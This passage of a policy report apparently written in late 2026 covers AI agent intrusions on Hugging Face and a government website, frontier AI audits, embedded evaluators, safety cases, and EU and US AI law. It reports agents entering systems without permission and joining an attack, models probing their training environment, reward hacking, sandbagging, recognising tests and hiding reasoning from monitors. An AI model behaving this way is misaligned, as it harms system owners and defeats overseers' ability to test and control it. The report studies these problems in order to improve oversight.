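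Late notice mattered even though the agent did little damage. The weakness it had found remained on a government website for nearly three months, where a criminal could also have found it. Without notice, the agency also couldn't preserve its own evidence or question OpenAI while the events were recent. In Bovens's terms, the forum couldn't question the actor because it didn't know there was any conduct to explain.

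A duty to report breaches of personal data wouldn't necessarily have covered this case, because OpenAI found no sign that its agent had accessed any. A more suitable rule would require a developer to name a contact who reads messages at all hours, and to tell a system's owner within a fixed period after learning that an agent had entered the system without permission. Neither requirement depends on the agent being especially intelligent or dangerous. Australia may have an opportunity to consider them, because its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

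### The case that these were ordinary failures

Some observers think the role of autonomous agents distracts from familiar security failings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the alerts that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, a company is responsible for its agents as it is for its other software and its staff. Shared passwords, ignored alarms and late notification are old problems with known solutions, and new theories of responsibility could give companies an excuse for not fixing them.

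The argument is right about who should be held responsible. Neither incident suggests that OpenAI was less responsible because its agents acted without instructions, and Chan and colleagues had already rejected that inference in a 2023 paper. The argument is also right about many of the remedies. OpenAI itself says that limiting permissions, separating systems and checking identities are as important as ever.

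It explains less well why the problem arose. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks in ways the designers hadn't intended, and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during one of the runs used to train the main model. This is also an organisational failure, but a conventional security review would not look for it. Anthropic has also disclosed cases of unauthorised access by its own models.

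The comparison with employees also fails because companies depend partly on staff who report wrongdoing or refuse to take part in it. METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Almost all the participants were copies of the same model, so they were likely to share its faults. A firm with 500 employees can usually count on more dissent, and its controls may rely on it even if nobody has written that down.

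Courts may still find the employment analogy useful. An employer can be liable for hiring someone it should have known was dangerous. A developer that tests powerful agents now has two public examples of what those agents may do, so it would struggle to argue that a similar intrusion was unforeseeable.

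## Extending audits to the developers of frontier systems

A court examines a developer's conduct after something has gone wrong. An audit can find the same faults earlier if the auditor can see them, but it helps only if someone with power over the developer acts on the report. Researchers and journalists have audited algorithms for about a decade, mostly from the outside. Auditing a frontier developer means examining a whole company from the inside, and Anthropic announced only in October 2026 that it had given outside evaluators access close to an employee's.

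### What made earlier audits effective

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest review of earlier audits. It identified 341 academic audit papers in the proceedings of FAccT and other computing conferences from 2018 to 2022. It then examined audits by journalists, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies, companies and governments, and looked for evidence that anything had changed as a result.

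Most of the academic audits measured errors or disparities in a product or model, and few included a demand that anyone fix them. Only 14% of the audit papers' abstracts contained the word "accountability". The audits' effects were usually unclear.

Journalists had the most visible effects. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using an audience-targeting tool for housing ads. They also helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Civil society groups often succeeded through the courts. In Idaho, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities.

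Effective auditors tended to name a system and its owner, make a specific demand, and work with the people the system had harmed or with others who could put pressure on the owner. These practices mattered more than when the audit took place or whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from a consultancy and set the audit's scope. The company announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

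This comparison can't establish how often each kind of audit works. Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations outside academia, whose failures are less likely to be on record. Academic work can also take years to have an effect. *Gender Shades*, for instance, eventually led companies to improve their software. But the comparison suggests that a more accurate audit won't achieve much if nobody is in a position to use it.

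Audit tools show a similar imbalance. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 of them and draws on interviews with 35 practitioners. Nearly half of the tools help auditors set standards, and about 30% help them measure performance. About a dozen support advocacy, and only two help auditors communicate their results. The catalogue ends in 2023 and consists mainly of English-language tools from Western organisations.

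Interviewees often complained about access to data. One said that companies usually admit only auditors who are willing to praise the technology. But a journalist said that inside access "can actually be a trap" that limits what an investigator sees, and preferred to analyse a system's outputs.

Auditing a system from outside works well for harms that have already left records. ProPublica, for example, could compare COMPAS scores with records of who was rearrested. No such records exist for a cyberattack that a model could carry out but hasn't, so to assess that risk an auditor needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

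### Auditing a company instead of a product

Brundage and colleagues proposed the frontier AI audit in January 2026. In such an audit, a third party checks a frontier developer's safety and security claims, and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards, using non-public information. The proposal covers four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons.
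- Unintended behaviour, which ranges from an agent permanently deleting important files to a model escaping human control.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or of users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or a chatbot's role in self-harm.

They compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier systems and caused very significant harm. This supports the list as a guide to serious accidents, but it can't show that the list includes everything important, because the comparison set aside lesser harms.

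The audit covers the whole company because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Developers run many models at once, including unreleased ones, and the most visible is often the best controlled. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an internal prototype, so an audit of ChatGPT wouldn't have covered them. A developer can also loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. And a company may protect its public service well but leave its training computers exposed, so a thief could copy the model and run it without the safeguards the auditor approved.

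Auditors would therefore examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters because even a secret training run needs chips. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for a month and its records account for 95% of that use. The other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month for a purpose the auditor can't identify.

How often auditors review something would depend on how quickly it changes. They might review a company's governance once or twice a year, and its training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur. Software would monitor the systems in use for changes. Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, such as a particular model version, and the finding would lapse when any of them no longer held.

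### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026. They are very uncertain and, for levels 3 and 4, assume large investments in research.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
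| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, through queries; chains of thought; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–600,000; available |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
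| 3, high | Years | All models and training data, full computing records, and any process or decision | That the monitoring equipment works and nobody has compromised it | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and physical tests of chips | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

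A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, she could rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release rules. At level 3, she could rule out large undisclosed training runs. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

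The levels measure how certain the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so a level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was the highest level audits had reached at the time, and that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's October 2025 review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models among the first level 1 audits. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, described in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions.

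METR then tried the approach on several developers at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents inside the companies might cause harm on purpose. According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which of this evidence METR published but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

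### Frontier audits and bias audits compared

| | Bias audit under New York's hiring law | Frontier AI audit as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One hiring tool | A developer and all its systems |
| Harm | Unequal selection rates by sex and race | Misuse, unintended behaviour, security failures and harmful social effects |
| Evidence | Records of past candidates, or test data | Tests, logs, internal documents and interviews |
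| Access | A table of results | From queries to complete access, depending on the level |
| Timing | Within the year before use | Continuous, with extra reviews after major changes |
| Standard for passing | None in the law | Regulations, industry practice and the company's own policies |
| Who can act on the result | The employer, the city, and applicants who sue | The company's managers and directors, regulators, customers, investors and insurers |

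Neither kind of audit has a satisfactory standard for passing. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue that an audit should test a system against published criteria and end in a clear pass or fail, so that people can act on it. The team included staff of BABL AI, which sells audits under the New York law, but the argument doesn't depend on their experience. Readers can't do much with an impact ratio of 0.75 unless they know what ratio is acceptable.

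Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for frontier systems. Until there are agreed criteria, auditors will often have to measure a company against its own policies, and a company with lax policies can satisfy them easily. Several developers have already weakened theirs. An auditor can reduce this problem by also comparing each company with the best practice among its competitors, though that won't help if they are all careless.

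The two proposals also differ on who should do the testing. Lam and colleagues prefer auditors to check the company's own tests, because an auditor who runs the tests herself may not judge them impartially. That works when a test is as simple as dividing one selection rate by another. Tests of frontier systems are much less reliable, and small changes in method can hide a dangerous ability. A level 2 auditor would therefore repeat some of the company's tests and devise her own.

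### What queries can't reveal

Frontier auditors rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things. Beth Barnes left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop such tests, and she founded METR in 2022 as a project of another non-profit. In 2024, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that she and many other researchers doubted whether adequate tests existed.

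In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators could still only send a model prompts and read its replies. Such tests can prove that a model is able to do something, because one success is enough. They are much worse at proving that it isn't. If a model fails dangerously with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

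If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts is about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. The rate could still be 0.5%, which would mean 5,000 failures a day for a system that handles a million similar requests daily.

More queries narrow the range, but they don't solve the other problems. If a safeguard blocks a dangerous request, the tester needs a version without safeguards to find out what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguard or stole the model. She may also need to train the model further to check whether it is hiding an ability, for example by deliberately underperforming to stay below a safety threshold, which is called sandbagging. She also can't confirm from the replies alone that the company will deploy the version she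 tested.

Auditors also can't use queries to test the systems that a company uses to control its models. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the software OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider with an ordinary account couldn't have run this test, because OpenAI's customers don't use that software.

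### Models that recognise a test

Even an auditor with excellent access learns much of what she knows from tests, and evaluation awareness can make their results misleading.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deception by AI models, reported with OpenAI that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. This single experiment doesn't provide an estimate for frontier models in general, but the increase is worrying because the training wasn't intended to teach the model about tests.

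Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the auditor will measure a rate of

(1 − a) × 10%.

At a = 2%, the auditor measures a misbehavior rate of 9.8%, and at a = 20.6% she measures about 7.9%, which is still a useful warning. At a = 80%, she measures only 2%, although the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use. She could correct the figure if she knew a, but researchers often estimate a from chains of thought, which are incomplete.

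Vohra and Ravikiran's bias audit suggested that models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI that found that awareness of evaluation and oversight does affect models' behaviour. In related work, as training progressed, models increasingly favoured what a grader seemed to want over what their users had asked for, which gives such models a reason to work out when a grader is present.

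Auditors can make their tests more realistic, for example by copying real tasks, but a more capable model may detect subtler clues that it is being tested. Auditors can also look for evidence that doesn't come from tests.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. The writer starts with the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives the evidence for each. A critic can then challenge a particular claim instead of the company's general assurance that it has been careful.

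Apollo's work at OpenAI illustrates how this might be done for a model that could recognise tests. The main question is whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
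3. The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, monitors would detect the reasoning.

Evaluation awareness mainly threatens the second claim. Training records and logs of real use provide evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model. If each of the four investigations had a 20% chance of missing a subversive model, and their errors were independent, the chance of all four missing it would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

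However, their errors are unlikely to be independent. If monitors can't detect the relevant reasoning, a search of OpenAI's logs may find no attempts because the model concealed them. The third claim then loses much of its support along with the fourth. In the worst case, a model that can hide its reasoning could pass every investigation that relies on reading it. Unlike a list of test scores, a good safety case shows these dependencies.

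The company normally writes its own safety case, so it has an interest in the conclusion and may leave out a claim it can't support. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify most or all of a safety case at level 2, and they cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting companies certify too much of their own work. They also want a safety case for the whole organisation, but no standard method exists yet for writing one.

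### The first embedded evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The companies have since kept their promises to different degrees.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

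Few other organisations have these rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also created an intermediate tier, whose members can publish without approval but see less than METR.

METR's access at Anthropic seems closest to level 2 on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues. It includes internal documents and conversations with staff across the company, but not the architecture of Anthropic's models, whereas a level 3 auditor could examine any system. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

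OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend). METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internals during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

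OpenAI's terms for Apollo are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that her team skipped a safety test and left no record of the decision. If OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limits Apollo's conclusions.

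Critics say this isn't the "employee level" access that Altman promised. One researcher told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI described METR's assessment as less extensive than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the limits the magazine describes come largely from the announcements. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

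The criticism is fair as a judgment on the promise, but the pilots could still be valuable as audits, because Apollo will see unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour that outsiders don't normally see. Apollo also has the right to describe what it couldn't examine, which makes the limits harder to hide. That part of its reports deserves as much attention as the findings.

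### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Whether these evaluators count as independent depends on the definition. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract with the company an internal auditor. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor whom the company pays if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. METR's team at Anthropic is therefore internal under Birhane and colleagues' definition but could be external under Lam and colleagues'.

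The most obvious conflict of interest arises when a company pays its own auditor. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, an auditor who charges $600,000 a year and hopes to keep a client for four more years has $2.4 million at stake when deciding how harsh to make a report. Financial auditors have faced the same temptation to be lenient, and the collapse of Enron showed how badly they can fail. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to avoid depending on one client, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At level 3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the company. They also propose a body to inspect and accredit the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after Enron.

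Accenture, Anthropic's other main evaluator, falls short of these standards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture also doesn't seem to meet one of Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators of frontier models, financial and operational independence, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

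METR avoids the problem of fees by accepting no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies provide access and free use of their models. But it still depends on developers for that access. If an evaluator publishes an embarrassing report, the developer may choose a different evaluator next time, and the first may have no other way to do its work.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. If a regulator assigned auditors to developers and paid them from a levy on the industry, the auditors would be much less dependent on the developers. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average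 of at least $200 million a year, while a level 3 audit might cost several million dollars. Finding enough qualified auditors would be harder than paying for them.

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its sensitive information policies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, evaluators will learn less from staff who think they could lose their jobs for talking. Contracts could help by stating exactly what employees may tell evaluators and protecting employees who share it.

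### Discrimination in the new audits

The four risk categories do not explicitly include discrimination, which was the main subject of earlier algorithm audits. An auditor could treat discrimination as unintended behaviour or as a breach of a relevant law. But Brundage and colleagues give mostly dramatic examples, and their comparison with past incidents excluded those that did not cause very significant harm.

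Discrimination often does a little harm to each of many people. Suppose employers use one model to screen 5 million applications a year, half of them from women, and it lowers each woman's chance of an interview by 2 percentage points. Women would lose 50,000 interviews a year, but probably none of them could tell that the model was responsible, and no single case would appear in a database of serious incidents.

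Leaving discrimination to other audits is defensible. Whether a system is fair depends on how it is used, and Brundage and colleagues say that frontier audits should work alongside assessments of particular sectors and deployments. Few auditors can investigate sabotage by a model, and those who can don't specialise in employment law.

Small deployers often can't test for bias or correct a closed model. The developer can do both, and its auditors will already have access to the model. None of the four assessments OpenAI has announced is about discrimination. Their subjects are urgent after the events of 2026, but if every frontier audit has the same priorities, a biased update could reach thousands of employers without any outside check.

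A frontier audit could cover bias in foreseeable uses, such as hiring, at modest cost. The lead auditor could hire a specialist to check how the developer tests for this bias, repeat some of the tests after each major update, and send the results to deployers. The lead auditor could also ask job seekers' groups and unions which uses to examine. Birhane and colleagues found that audits achieved more when auditors worked with the people affected, but most plans for auditing frontier developers don't include them.

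## How laws divide automated decisions from frontier models

Legislators have mostly treated discrimination and catastrophic risk separately, as the new audits do. The European Union covers both in one act but under separate rules, and American states pass separate laws for each. A developer that sells a frontier model to an employer can have duties under both sets of rules, but they still don't cover some of the harm the model could do.

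### Two technologies in a California hearing paper

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained the reasoning for this division in *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The paper treats automated decision systems as fairly simple tools whose failures are common and well documented. For example, a sepsis-prediction tool used in hundreds of American hospitals missed two-thirds of cases. Frontier models can do far more, and in May 2025 the committee considered their worst risks "speculative and remote" but potentially catastrophic.

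One of the committee's examples is a drug-design program that researchers altered in 2022 to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The program made no decisions about people and was small by frontier standards, so a law on automated decisions or frontier models would probably not cover it.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required safeguards, outside audits and the ability to shut the model down. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers models based on their size but mainly requires disclosure.

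### The EU's two tracks

The EU's AI Act regulates some systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and credit scoring. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document it, design it for human oversight and keep it accurate and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it meets these requirements. Providers of hiring software normally do this assessment themselves, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system.

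A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, whatever their use. Their developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The summary addresses the largest omission from most system cards, which is information about training data.

Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its most advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. They must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

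Engineers often estimate the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It exceeds the EU's threshold but not the 10²⁶ threshold in American frontier laws. Either number is only a proxy for danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing.

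A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

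The duties for models began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Duties for listed uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. The EU can already penalise a developer for failing to test a model for cyberattacks, while companies that sell hiring software have another year before they must check it for bias under the act.

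### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because developers operate across the country. Colorado's law instead covers automated decisions.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Auditor | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
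| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | None required | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Assessing or auditing AI | Meet state rules for verification organisations; join a register of auditors | The laws regulate auditors | Apparently none for developers | Signed 9 September 2026; normally in force from 1 January 2027 |
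| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | Possibly one audit, when a developer first qualifies | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in New York, plus an annual audit | Independent; the developer chooses and pays | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
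| Colorado SB 189 | Software that materially influences a decision about a job, home, loan or other listed opportunity | Document the system, notify people, explain adverse decisions, offer human review | None required | The attorney general can sue, but until 2030 must first allow 60 days to fix a curable violation | 1 January 2027 |

Sources disagree about whether Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say it is in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, but Capitol News Illinois reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. That would make Illinois only the first to require annual audits.

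The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The auditor's fee can't depend on the findings, and the auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other. Courts could interpret "financial interest" in a way that excludes an auditor like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

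However, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has made the required disclosures and followed its own safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the act doesn't set any, so a developer with lax thresholds can pass the audit.

Illinois's fines are also small. The state can fine a developer at most $3 million for a repeat violation, while the EU's maximum for a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue is $1.2 billion. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a level 2 audit at $1 million or more, so the maximum fine for a first skipped audit could be less than the cost of a thorough one. A developer would still have reasons to comply, including its reputation and the higher fine for a second violation.

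Illinois also protects employees who report dangers, but only if they report to government authorities or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't clearly cover an engineer who speaks to an embedded evaluator, as two of the employees OpenAI dismissed say they did.

California's two September laws may help improve the auditors. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text is only 1,669 words long (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), which leaves little room for technical detail.

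Colorado has moved in the other direction. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Colorado replaced the act on 14 May, weeks before it was due to take effect. The new law focuses on notice and documentation, and xAI's lawsuit could still delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

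### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for what others do with their products. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute, and critics dispute whether the administration has the power to override state laws without one.

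A bipartisan bill in Congress would make frontier models mainly a federal matter and leave automated decisions to the states. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding requirements for those developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate companies that deploy or use AI.

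In June the same sponsors had circulated a draft with much stronger enforcement than Illinois has. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would have checked developers every six months, and each violation would have carried a fine of up to $1 million per day.

Trahan proposed a change on 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Her "floor preemption" would make the federal law a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may proceed without Obernolte. By early December Congress had passed neither version, so the state laws remained in place.

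At a panel that month, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who opposed freezing state laws for three years because that is "a lifetime in AI". Schruers's argument applies better to laws on automated decisions, which can affect small companies, than to frontier laws whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue.

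### One hiring tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer sells a frontier model to a retailer as a tool for ranking job applicants, and the retailer uses it in Munich and Denver. In Denver, 500 men and 500 women apply, and the retailer interviews the 100 highest-ranked applicants, 62 men and 38 women. The impact ratio, which is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 38/62, or 0.61.

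| Task | Munich, under the EU's AI Act | Denver, under state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for dangerous capabilities | Developer | Developer, under its published framework |
| Check the ranking tool for bias | Developer, from December 2027 | No express duty |
| Document the tool's uses and limits | Developer, from December 2027 | Developer, from January 2027 |
| Tell applicants about the tool | Retailer, from December 2027 | Retailer, from January 2027 |
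| Explain a rejection | Retailer, if Article 86 applies | Retailer, within 30 days |
| Have an independent auditor check the rankings | Nobody | Nobody |

No AI law requires anyone in Denver to calculate the ratio of 0.61. Colorado's new law lets a rejected applicant correct wrong data and request human review (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Neither would reveal a difference between groups. She could sue under existing discrimination law, but she would first need some reason to suspect discrimination. A court could divide the fault between the developer and the retailer, and Colorado voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). In New York City, the retailer would have to publish an impact ratio if it relied on the rankings heavily enough.

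In Munich, the developer would have to check the tool for bias before selling it, but it wouldn't have the retailer's applicants to test it on. The retailer would have those applicants but no express duty to compare their selection rates. An audit of the developer under Illinois law wouldn't help detect bias either, because it concerns catastrophic risk.

The duties shift to the retailer if it buys general access to the model and writes its own instructions for ranking applicants. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the provider. The retailer would itself have to manage the risks and assess the tool, though it has never seen the training data. The developer normally has to help, but it owes less help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do with a sentence in its terms of use. The retailer may then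 be unable to fulfil its duties.

Neither set of laws deals well with a biased update that reaches thousands of employers at once. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes widespread harm to fundamental rights, so the Commission could treat such an update as a systemic risk. But discrimination isn't among the four risks that the code of practice requires developers to always assess. Illinois limits catastrophic risk to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, which excludes discrimination.

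### Whether separate laws mean the older tools failed

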